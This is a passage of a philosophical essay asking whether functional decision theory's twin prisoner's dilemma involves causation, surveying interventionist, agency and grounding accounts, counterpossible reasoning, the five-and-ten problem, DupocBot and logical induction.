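Under the permissive reading, some odd things count as causes. Suppose one variable represents whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard, and another represents whether it is warm-blooded. Setting the first to "lizard" changes the second, so being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness. Some philosophers accept this, but others find it unclear what changing a kitten into a lizard would mean, and prefer to talk about genes and metabolism, which someone could actually alter.

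F is more like the kitten than the moon. An engineer can rewrite the file, but the machines then compute a different function, and F still yields "cooperate" on that input. She cannot change that output, and no established theory describes what would follow if it changed. On the strict reading, F is therefore not a cause of anything.

The function may still be relevant to what the machines do. Physics may contain dependence that the strict reading does not count as causal. In one kind of experiment, two particles fly apart with their spins linked by a conservation law, so measuring one reveals something about the other, however far away it is. The permissive reading seems to count this link as causal, and arguably so do regularity accounts and counterfactual accounts like Lewis's. But physicists usually take certain theorems to show that nobody can use one particle's spin to manipulate the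 other's. The link is therefore not causal on the strict reading, and most physicists agree that it isn't, though philosophers still argue about it.

This example helps defenders of FDT against the charge of dualism, because people don't call physicists dualists for believing in linked spins. But it doesn't support FDT's advice that an agent choose as if her decision settled what happens in the other room, because an experimenter can't use one particle to control the other.

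### Variables that can be set independently

Woodward also restricts which variables may appear together in a causal graph. It must be possible in principle to set each variable to any of its values while separate interventions set the others to any of theirs. Variables whose values are linked by logic, mathematics or definition therefore cannot appear in the same graph.

Cholesterol is a common example. Suppose a doctor defines total cholesterol as the sum of two types, one harmful and one harmless. She can't raise the total while holding both types fixed, so it makes no sense to ask how the total affects the heart beyond the effects of the two types. A graph with all three variables would therefore include the same quantity twice.

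The file and the two acts meet the requirement. Each has two possible values, and a technician with access to everything could produce all eight combinations. For instance, she could leave the file prescribing cooperation, jam the agent's machine on "defect", and leave the twin's machine running normally.

If F replaces the file, it isn't strictly speaking a variable, because it has only one possible value. Suppose we let it vary anyway, as FDT does, and take A and B to be the outputs of machines that compute the function correctly. Then six of the eight combinations of values for F, A and B are contradictory, because a machine that computes a function correctly can't give a different answer from the function. If A and B are instead the physical presses, a cosmic ray can make them differ from F, but F still has only one possible value.

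So FDT's graph is not a causal graph by Woodward's standard. Defenders who say that the dependence is logical may welcome this conclusion, but they still calculate with the "do" operator. Pearl justifies that method on the grounds that each equation describes a mechanism someone could disrupt without disrupting the others. If one of the variables is mathematical, the method needs a different justification.

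Independent setting also bears on Kim's exclusion argument, according to which a man's thirst causes nothing because the firing of his neurons is already enough to cause what he does. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. To show that thirst makes no difference, one would have to change the man's thirst without changing his neurons. No experiment could do this, because thirst supervenes on the state of the brain, meaning that it can't change unless something in the brain does. Woodward concludes that properties like thirst can be causes.

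If he is right, running a cooperative program can cause the agent's machine to press "cooperate", even though its circuits are also sufficient to cause this. This supports the general claim that software can be a cause. However, it concerns a state of one machine, and a technician who changes that state still changes nothing in the other room.

### Two graphs of the same dilemma

People can therefore disagree about causation because they imagine changing different variables. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, develop a type of graph that makes explicit which variable is being changed. They are partly interested in AI systems, because software can be copied and inspected in ways that people can't.

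An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the decision, the prediction and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a mechanism variable for each, which determines how the original variable responds to its influences. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy, a rule for what to do given what she sees. An accurate predictor responds to this policy, so an arrow runs from the policy to the mechanism behind the prediction. In this graph, an agent who follows CDT intervenes on her decision, while one who follows FDT intervenes on her policy.

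The twins' dilemma has two graphs because we can imagine a change of policy in two ways. Each twin's policy is the compiled source code, meaning the code translated into instructions that the machine can run.

- **The physical graph:** Someone alters the compiled program on the agent's machine. The twin's program came from the same source but sits on another machine, so it stays the same. The source code is a common cause with one arrow to the agent's policy and another to her twin's.
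- **The logical graph:** Someone alters how the code compiles wherever anybody compiles it. The twin's policy then changes too, and an arrow runs from the agent's policy to her twin's.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that FDT combines two ideas that people often run together. One is the logical reading of an intervention. The other is updatelessness, Dai's idea of choosing without first updating on one's observations. They separate the ideas by working out what each combination recommends:

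| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT without updatelessness | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT chooses policies instead of acts. It takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without any logical arrows, because an agent's policy can physically influence a predictor who examines it. Newcomb's problem is therefore a poor test of influence without causation. The twins are the best test among these cases, because only they require the logical reading. Even an agent who chooses her whole policy can't physically alter the program in the other room.

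The logical graph has a serious weakness, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. Nobody knows, even in principle, what experiment would reveal the result of a logical intervention. An agent can discover the probabilities that the other theories need. For EDT, she can watch similar agents and record how they fare. For CDT, she can assign acts to similar agents at random, as in a medical trial, provided that she does so from outside and no predictor can foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, she can assign policies at random.

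In the simple twin case, an experimenter can edit the shared file before the engineer copies it and watch both machines change, which gives the same payoffs that FDT uses. This workaround requires that she already know the two machines run the same program, and that both got it from the same place. It isn't available for the human and alien calculators, which have no shared file to edit.

The direction of the arrow in the logical graph is also suspicious. MacDermott and colleagues draw it from the agent's policy to her twin's because they model the world from the agent's point of view, though they mention that one could instead imagine the two policies causing each other. From the twin's point of view the arrow would run the other way, but the direction of a causal arrow doesn't normally depend on point of view. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph avoids this problem by putting the function above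 both twins, but then the agent changes a mathematical variable.

MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT if the aim is only to get good recommendations. It has no epistemic problem, and it seems to differ from FDT only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

### Causes as means to ends

The accounts considered so far treat causation as existing whether or not anyone makes use of it. On the agency account of Peter Menzies and Huw Price, the idea of a cause comes from the experience of doing one thing to get another. One event causes a distinct event if and only if bringing about the first would be "an effective means by which a free agent could bring about" the second. The test is how probable the second event would be if an agent brought about the first by a free act with no earlier history.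 Someone who freely moves a barometer's needle does not make a storm more probable, so moving the needle does not cause the storm.

It is unclear what this implies for the twins. If a free act must be independent of everything that came before, the agent acts freely only when something breaks the connection between her act and her program, and then she can infer nothing about her twin from her act. But if a free act is just her own unforced choice, her twin matches it every time. Cooperating then looks like a very effective means of having a cooperative twin, and so like a cause.

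Woodward thinks we should define an intervention by its causal features alone, without using the notion of a free act. Price replies that his and Menzies's view is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes, and that the agent's perspective still has a place in the view when it is described properly. The dispute matters here because Price later applies the agency view to Newcomb's problem.

*"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) starts from an example of Michael Dummett's. Dummett imagines discovering that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that the envelope would not contain a bill, even though somebody had sealed it the day before. In 1954 he called such a connection "quasi-causal", much as Leslie later would.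 By 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation.

Price and Liu change the example so that saying "Click!" costs Dummett tuppence. This makes it a Newcomb problem, because whatever is in the envelope, he saves tuppence by keeping quiet. A causal decision theorist will tell him to keep quiet. But if saying "Click!" causes the envelope to contain no bill, as Dummett later maintained, then he should pay even according to causal decision theory. So Dummett and the causal decision theorist need to settle what counts as a cause, and Price and Liu argue that the causal decision theorist has no good way to do so.

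If she uses a criterion that does not mention rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects, Dummett can ask why a rational agent should respect that rule when people who ignore it get fewer bills. If she instead defines causes as whatever it is rational to use as means, she can't tell whether saying "Click!" is a cause until she knows whether it is rational to say it, but she was supposed to work out what is rational from what causes what. Price and Liu argue that turning to counterfactuals doesn't help, because the disputants also disagree about what would have happened if Dummett had kept quiet.

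The same argument applies to the twins. If a causal decision theorist says that cooperating is pointless because it doesn't cause the twin to cooperate, she must say what she means by "cause". The interventionist test gives a clear verdict, but she must still explain why an agent whose choice is not an intervention should reason as if it were. If she uses the agency account, she has to decide whether cooperating is a good means to a million dollars before she can say whether it is a cause.

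Some correlations are still not causal on this view. People who gave up cigarettes to avoid cancer would have the smoker's lesion as often as anyone else, and both sides can predict this without first agreeing about causes. Price and Liu would put the twins among the contested cases, where both sides agree about who ends up richer but disagree about what caused it.

In an earlier paper, *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) supports this approach with an analogy to chance. Lewis held that it is part of the meaning of "chance" that an agent's confidence should match the chances she knows of. He allowed an exception for someone with a reliable crystal ball. If it shows that a fair coin will land heads, she should be confident of heads even though the chance is one half. Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's advice to take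 both boxes in Newcomb problems, because a very reliable predictor gives the agent much the same sort of information. Ned Hall had suggested describing crystal-ball cases as ones in which the chances are strange. Price proposes that Newcomb problems are likewise cases where causation is strange, rather than cases where an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause.

Price expects readers to call this a verbal trick, since relabelling an act can't make it rational. The objection has some force. His argument doesn't show that a change in one room would alter the other, and he and the interventionist could agree about every experiment on the two machines while using the word "cause" differently. The argument from riches also relies on the premise that the richer agent chose better, which Lewis rejected. But Price's argument does show that the word "cause" can't settle the dispute, because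 a critic who says the link between the twins isn't causal must still explain why the agent should ignore it.

### Grounding

Some things depend on others without any process or delay. Xanthippe became a widow the moment Socrates died, and would have even if she had been on the far side of the world, because no signal had to reach her. Philosophers say that his death "grounds" her widowhood, meaning that it is what makes her a widow.

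Jonathan Schaffer argues that grounding closely resembles causation. Both run in one direction, both support explanations, and the same kind of equations can represent both. Alastair Wilson goes further and holds that grounding is a kind of causation, which he calls metaphysical causation. The two views seem promising for FDT because they allow one thing to depend on another instantly, at any distance, without a process connecting them.

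Neither view links the twins' acts directly. Xanthippe is a widow in virtue of Socrates' death, but the twin doesn't press "cooperate" in virtue of anything in the agent's room. His press is grounded in his own machine, and it would have happened even if the agent's machine had never existed.

The function is a better candidate, because each machine may display "cooperate" partly in virtue of the mathematical fact about what its function yields. On Schaffer's view, the function would then relate to the two acts much as a common cause does. On Wilson's view, it could literally be a common cause, though a metaphysical one, unlike Spohn's, which is a state of the agent's mind. Defenders would have to show that the mathematical fact grounds the physical one, and answer the objection that a machine's behaviour determines which function it computes.

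Even then, a common ground gives the agent no more influence over her twin than a common cause would. For her to influence him through the function, her act would have to ground the function's output, and that output would have to ground his act. But because the twins are alike, the output would also ground her own act, so her act would help to ground itself. Most philosophers who believe in grounding rule out such circles. FDT avoids the circle by having the agent suppose a change in the function from the start, instead of having her act change it.

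### The verdicts compared

| Account | Does one twin's act cause the other's? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity (Hume) | Yes on the simplest version, if one twin acts first. No if they act together, or if causes must be joined to their effects. | The acts always match, but so do the Manchester hooters and the London workers. |
| Counterfactual (Lewis) | No | A small miracle in one room changes one act and leaves the other alone. |
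| Process (Salmon, Dowe) | No | Nothing that carries energy or momentum passes between the rooms. |
| Interventionist (Pearl, Woodward) | No. The shared file causes both acts, and the function does so only on the permissive reading. | Damaging one machine leaves the other unchanged, and nobody can change what a function yields. |
| Agency (Menzies and Price) | Disputed | It depends on whether cooperating is an effective means to a cooperative twin, which is what the decision theorists disagree about. |
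| Grounding (Schaffer, Wilson) | No. The function might ground both acts, which for Wilson would make it a kind of cause. | Each act has its grounds in its own machine, and a common ground does not make one act depend on the other. |

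## Supposing that a function gives another output

FDT requires an agent to set a variable that has only one possible value, the output of her decision function on her input. If that output is "cooperate", she evaluates defecting by supposing that it is "defect", even though the function could not have yielded that. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the problem is fatal, because FDT cannot recommend any action without making one.

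### Why everything follows from an impossibility

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals. On this account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. If A is impossible, there is no world where A holds and B fails, so the conditional counts as true whatever B is. Philosophers call such conditionals "vacuously true".

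Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate this with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. On the standard account, it is true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised, and also true that if he had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Most people would accept the first and reject the second.

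The same problem arises in the twin case. The agent wants to know what she would get if her function yielded "defect". On the standard account, it is true that her twin would defect too and she would get $1,000, but also that her twin would cooperate and she would get $1,001,000, and that the engineer would hand her a billion dollars. She therefore can't use this account to compare defecting with cooperating.

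Classical logic gives the same result without mentioning worlds:

1. Suppose that the function yields "defect".
2. Anyone who works through the code can prove that it yields "cooperate", and therefore that it does not yield "defect".
3. From the first step, it follows that either the function yields "defect" or the twin's room is full of gold, since an "either-or" statement is true if one half is.
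4. The second step rules out the first half, so the twin's room is full of gold.

Vacuists hold that all counterpossibles are true, a view Timothy Williamson defends for its logical strength. Non-vacuists think that some are false. FDT requires some version of non-vacuism, because it requires "if my function yielded 'defect', my twin would cooperate" to be false.

### Schwarz's three worries

Mathematicians often reason from impossible suppositions, but Schwarz argues that this practice counts against FDT rather than for it. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds one. This would give a prime larger than the largest prime, which is a contradiction, so the supposition is false. Schwarz points out that mathematicians who argue like this accept anything they can derive from the supposition, even a contradiction.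 If FDT's suppositions work this way, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

Huang and Wen draw a different lesson from proofs by contradiction, which they say vacuism has trouble explaining because it can't distinguish a serious hypothesis from an absurd one. Both observations seem right. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime could infer that the moon is made of cheese, but she takes only the steps that interest her. However, she is trying to reach a contradiction, whereas an agent who follows FDT has to stop before reaching one and can't learn from mathematical practice where to stop.

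Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs remain coherent under the supposition. The agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since someone who is unsure whether 0 equals 1 can't calculate anything. But those axioms entail that her function yields "cooperate". She therefore gives probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something that follows from them, which violates the laws of probability. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT with Joyce's theorem that agents whose beliefs and preferences meet certain conditions maximise expected utility. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something.

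Schwarz also worries about the function's other outputs. The same function might make the agent cooperate with her twin and look both ways before she crosses a road. A single line of code might be responsible for both outputs, so supposing that the function outputs "defect" in the sealed room might also require supposing that it outputs something different at the roadside. If so, she might cooperate with her twin to stay safe on the road. Schwarz warns that FDT would then sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

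Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent who follows FDT also has an easier task than reasoning about impossibilities in general, because she only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. People are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them.

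The comparison with open conjectures works for an agent who has not yet worked out her function's output, because she, like the mathematician, doesn't know which of her suppositions is impossible. But it doesn't help an agent who already knows the output, and it doesn't show that there is a fact about what would follow if the output were different. Bentham's Bulldog asks how there could be a truth about which other mathematical facts would differ if one of them did. This question matters less for exact copies, because they run the same function, but a predictor usually runs a different program from the agent's.

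### Whichever function I use

Schwarz suggests that FDT could avoid the problem by having the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who defects in this situation, instead of supposing that a mathematical function has a different output. What she supposes is possible, since there could be such agents.

Kocurek explains the difference using the philosophers' distinction between rigid and non-rigid terms. A rigid term picks out the same thing whatever we suppose. "Eight" is rigid, so eight could not have been an odd number. "The number of planets" is not rigid. There are eight planets, but the number of planets could have been odd, because there might have been seven. "My decision function" can be read either way. If it rigidly names the function the agent actually uses, "my decision function yields 'defect'" could not have been true. If it means whichever function she uses, the sentence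 could have been true, because she might have used another.

Kocurek thinks the non-rigid reading arguably preserves the verdicts that FDT's supporters want. The agent still takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion case. In a version of Death in Damascus where she would lose a night's sleep by fleeing, she stays in Damascus. This reading also lets an agent who is unsure of her own decision procedure take that uncertainty into account.

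This is close to FDT′ ("FDT-prime"), a rule that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected because Newcomb's predictor has predicted the output of the function the agent actually uses. Their objection works if the agent imagines changing functions after the prediction. But she could instead imagine having been a different kind of agent all along. The reliable predictor would then have examined a different agent and made a different prediction. This involves only ordinary causation and nothing impossible, so their argument against FDT′ seems to fail for Newcomb's problem, the example it uses.

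Kocurek checks three cases but not the twins, which are harder for the non-rigid reading. If the agent had used a function that defects, the source file might have been different, which would have changed her twin as well, or somebody might have altered only her machine. The phrase "whichever function I use" leaves open which of these she should imagine.

An alien twin shares no file with her that she could suppose to be different. If she had used a different function, the alien would still have used his. She could instead suppose that the function they share yields "defect", which is possible because they might have shared a different function. But this supposition holds fixed that the two of them match, and a causal decision theorist will ask why she should hold that fixed rather than what the alien does. The non-rigid reading therefore avoids impossible suppositions most easily where physical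 causes already explain the connection. It does so less easily for the alien twin, the case that was meant to show dependence without any shared history.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also relies on a supposition that could be true. He judges decision theories by what would happen if education or policy made a whole population follow one of them. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is his own "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. Since people could follow a different theory, nobody has to imagine a function with a different output. But an outsider uses this intervention to compare theories, and it doesn't settle what an agent in a sealed room should suppose about her own program.

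### Agents who know their own code

Kocurek thinks that the problem of counterpossibles returns for agents who satisfy a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Such an agent is certain which function she uses, and remains certain when she supposes that her function yields something else. For her, the two readings of "my decision function" are equivalent, so she can't avoid the problem by supposing that she used a different function.

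A person might satisfy the condition after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A decision theorist might also satisfy it if she is so convinced of a theory that she is sure she would use it whatever it recommended. But Kocurek thinks the condition is more reasonable for artificial agents, which may have access to their own source code. FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start. They often ask what FDT recommends, which suggests they are thinking of an agent who knows that she follows FDT.

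Knowing one's code is not quite enough to satisfy the condition. A woman who knows that she is right-handed can still suppose that she is left-handed. Similarly, a program that has read its own source code could suppose that its engineer had written something else. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume without explanation that the agent holds her own theory fixed. The alien twin suggests one reason for this assumption. If the agent imagined using a different function, her choice would have no bearing on the alien's. The twins in the original example are programs, and FDT's recommendation to them depends on the rigid reading, so its defenders need an account of impossible suppositions.

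### Three ways to suppose the impossible

Kocurek argues that such accounts exist and lists three kinds. One adds impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals. Another adds mathematical variables to causal models. The third, which he favours, treats impossible suppositions as shifts in the meaning of words.

In Daniel Nolan's version of the first account, a counterfactual is still true if its second part holds in the closest worlds where its first part holds, but some of those worlds can be impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children would have been cured" is then false, because the closest impossible world in which he succeeds is otherwise much like ours. Nolan also proposed that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

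Kocurek notes that an agent who satisfies Counterfactual Robustness breaks Nolan's rule that possible worlds should be considered before impossible ones. Her function yields "defect" in some possible worlds, namely those where she uses a different function. But because she holds her function fixed, she skips these and goes straight to an impossible world. FDT therefore needs a different ranking of worlds from Nolan's.

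The twin case shows how much depends on the ranking. Suppose that the twins' function in fact yields "cooperate". Here are three impossible worlds in which the same function yields "defect":

| Which machines do what the function says | Agent | Twin | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | defects | defects | $1,000 |
| Only the agent's | defects | cooperates | $1,001,000 |
| Neither | cooperates | cooperates | $1,000,000 |

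If the function outputs "cooperate", as it actually does, both machines cooperate and the agent receives $1,000,000. If she compares this with the world in the top row, cooperating earns her $999,000 more than defecting, which is FDT's answer. If she compares it with the middle row, defecting earns her $1,000 more, which is CDT's answer. If she compares it with the bottom row, the two options earn her the same amount.

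A ranking like Lewis's, which gives great weight to matching the actual facts, seems to favour the bottom row, where every wire and button press stays as it is and only a mathematical fact is different. But a world where the agent cooperates doesn't help her evaluate defection. To get FDT's answer, its defenders have to say that the link between a working machine and its function matters more than the physical facts in both rooms. They need an argument for this that doesn't assume that the twins' choices depend on each other.

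Huang and Wen's logic of impossible worlds resolves a different difficulty and leaves this one unsolved. They object that earlier systems treat all impossibilities alike. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can still reason that if it had atomic number 50, it would be a metal. We would lose that inference if we evaluated the supposition in a world without logical laws. They therefore separate worlds that break only metaphysical necessities, such as gold's atomic number, from worlds that break the laws of logic. Classical logic still holds in the first kind, but in the second a sentence and its negation can both be true.

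It is unclear whether this scheme should place a function's wrong output in worlds where classical logic holds or in worlds where it fails. In the first case, the agent can reason normally but must give up some of the arithmetic that fixes the function's output. In the second, a model can make any collection of sentences true. In both cases, somebody has to specify which worlds are relevant to the twin's act, because the logic does not determine this.

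The second kind of account gives a direct answer. Kocurek cites Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley, among others, for extending causal models with variables for facts that could not have been otherwise. FDT's graph is a model of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer an operator, which they call "true", that takes any logical sentence and returns what the world would be like if that sentence held. They don't know how to define one, so their agent sets the value of a function node and follows the arrows that someone has already drawn.

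This deals with several of the earlier problems. The arrows from the function node to both machines select the top row of the table. The agent never derives a contradiction, because she recalculates only what lies downstream of the node, not every logical consequence of her supposition. Each input has its own node, so she can change her function's output in the sealed room without changing its output at the roadside. However, whoever draws the graph settles all of this in advance, and if two people draw different arrows, the method gives them no way to determine who is right.

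*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies a similar idea to game theory. Game theorists usually assume that when one player considers changing her policy, the other players' policies stay the same. In this framework, players instead take possible functional relations between them into account when they evaluate such a change. The paper defines an "embedded equilibrium" as one in which each player's policy is the best response when everyone evaluates changes this way. Mutual cooperation is such an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. This shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players already agree on how their policies depend on each other, but not what makes that agreement correct.

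The third kind of account, which Kocurek developed partly with Ethan Jerzak, does not use impossible worlds. If somebody says "if whales were fish, there would be fish that breathe air", we can take her to be using "fish" in a wider sense and then describing the world as it is. Kocurek suggests that agents reason from impossible suppositions in the same way, by trying out other interpretations of their words.

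Kocurek uses this idea to answer Schwarz's worry about coherence. If an agent gives probability 1 to a sentence of the form "A and not A", she seems to give probability 1 to both A and not-A, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the "not" in her thoughts may mean something different from the "not" in the laws of probability. We can use one symbol for the word as she interprets it under the supposition and another for ordinary negation. She can then be certain of "A and not A" in her sense of "not" while giving probability 0 to A together with its ordinary negation, and her probabilities still obey the laws as we state them.

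This answer to the coherence worry looks sound, but it doesn't determine what to do in the twin case. The agent could reinterpret the name of her function so that it stands for one that yields "defect", but she must still decide whether to say, under the new interpretation, that the machine in the other room runs the function with that name. Kocurek concedes that only some alternative interpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, so in a sense the problem remains. He also suggests that artificial agents could use machine learning to find out which graphs or rankings give them the most utility in typical situations. They might well learn useful ones, but a causal decision theorist would say that they had learned which habits are beneficial, not what their choices cause.

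### Five dollars or ten

An impossible supposition can badly mislead a program that reasons about its own code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. But if it can work out its own behaviour, it can prove that it will not take one of the two bills.

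An EDT agent already has trouble here. To evaluate an act, it divides the probability of the act and a given outcome together by the probability of the act. If it is certain it won't take the $5, both numbers are zero and the result is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares handle this by leaving out any act with probability zero, but then an EDT agent that is certain it will take both of Newcomb's boxes takes both, because it has no other option to consider.

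Demski and Garrabrant's agent uses proofs instead of probabilities. It knows its own source code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

It seems that no such proof could exist. But consider the sentence S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." The following argument shows that the agent can prove S:

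1. Suppose that there is a proof of S. Given enough time, the agent finds it.
2. According to S, the $5 is the better choice, so the agent takes the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In classical logic, an "if-then" sentence with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, then S is true. The agent can establish this itself, because it knows its own code.
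6. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S.
7. So there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and that sentence is true only because the agent takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent has made no logical mistake. It went wrong by using an ordinary "if-then" sentence to find out what would happen if it took the $10. When the "if" part is false, such a sentence is true whatever comes after "then", which is the same problem that vacuous truth caused for the twins.

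Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. If it instead looked for any proof that ranks the two acts, starting with the shortest, it would take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it doesn't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict, so in a complicated enough universe the agent would find it first.

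*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an adversary could also exploit the weakness by handing such an agent a proof of what it will do. The paper describes a remedy, which is to make the agent willing to defy any proof that it will take a particular act. If the agent found a proof that it would take the $5, it would take the $10. The argument then fails at its second step, because a proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5.

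This stops the agent from knowing its own choice too early, but doesn't ensure that its beliefs about the alternatives are sensible. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about adding uncertainty. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about the case where it does. Making the agent occasionally choose at random works better, provided it can't predict when this will happen, because it then sees what each act leads to.

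Even so, the results of acting unpredictably may differ from the results of acting as usual. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. She might benefit from a single random theft, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might excuse it as an anomaly, but she would lose the job if she had a policy of stealing. In the twin case, if one machine defects at random while the other runs normally, the defector gets $1,001,000. An agent that learned from such episodes would conclude, like a causal decision theorist, that defecting earns more.

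People have no trouble with the five-and-ten problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this odd thought still counts against taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people do something here that nobody yet understands. They reply to the suggestion that agents simply invent their counterfactuals by saying that it doesn't explain how intelligent agents invent useful ones. People's success with the problem supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that reasonable methods exist. But it gives little support to the particular suppositions FDT needs, because people choose sensibly between bills without forming any view about copies of themselves.

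Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The program reads its opponent's code and makes a limited search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, finding a proof that they cooperate would make both programs cooperate, so a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists. If their search limits are large enough, both programs find it and cooperate.

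DupocBot thus cooperates with its twin without evaluating what would happen if it defected, so it never has to suppose anything impossible. For the same reason, it is not a general decision theory. It follows a fixed rule that its designer chose, and it would also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. DupocBot shows that two programs can coordinate by reasoning about shared code. Causal decision theorists can accept this and still say that DupocBot would have been better off defecting once its opponent was going to cooperate.

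### Not yet knowing the answer

The five-and-ten problem arises because the agent can prove what it will do. Most deliberating agents, however, have not finished working out their own choice, so they are uncertain about a logical fact. Perhaps they can suppose that they make either choice without supposing anything they know to be impossible.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from mathematics alone, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so the laws of probability require an agent to be equally sure of both. Yet a person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give a probability of 10% that it is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time.

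"Logical Induction" treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the share costs 50 cents, the algorithm currently gives the sentence a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. Roughly, the prices must not allow any trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited amount to make unlimited profits. It follows that the algorithm learns many patterns long before it can prove them. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each about a 10% chance of being a 7.

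*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that a program could use a logical inductor to predict its opponent in a game. DupocBot and similar programs either find a proof in time or don't, whereas a program with a logical inductor could become steadily more confident that its opponent will cooperate. The twins could use a logical inductor too. Before the agent has worked out her function's output, she might give "my function yields 'defect'" a probability of 40%. Her probability that her twin defects, given that her function yields "defect", is then well defined, and it is close to 1 if she has learned that the two machines always agree. She therefore gets FDT's answer in the twin case without a special account of counterpossibles.

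But logical induction does not guarantee that her beliefs about impossible suppositions are sensible, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have talked about certain unusual elliptic curves. Once the theorem was proved, it was equally valid to answer that 1 would equal 2. The earlier answer seems more reasonable. A logical inductor probably gives such answers while the question is open, but they can't prove that it does. In the long run it assigns zero probability to the theorem being false, and then nothing ensures that its probabilities conditional on the theorem being false make sense.

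The algorithm is also extremely inefficient, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on a particular question, such as what the agent's own function will output. Most of its guarantees concern what happens eventually, so they may not help the agent in the sealed room, who has to choose on Friday.

Even a perfect method of this kind might not give defenders of FDT what they want. The agent would ask how likely her twin is to defect, given that her function outputs "defect". This is a question about evidence, so her theory would be a form of EDT applied to functions instead of acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some of FDT's supporters hope for such an evidential version.

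Bentham's Bulldog objects that conditioning on the function's output would give FDT the same problems as EDT in cases that FDT was supposed to handle better. If a predictor checks only whether the agent has a gene that correlates with two-boxing, learning that her function yields "one box" is evidence that she lacks the gene and that the opaque box is full. She would therefore take one box, although FDT is supposed to ignore such correlations. In the smoking lesion problem, learning that her function yields "smoke" can likewise be evidence that she has the lesion.

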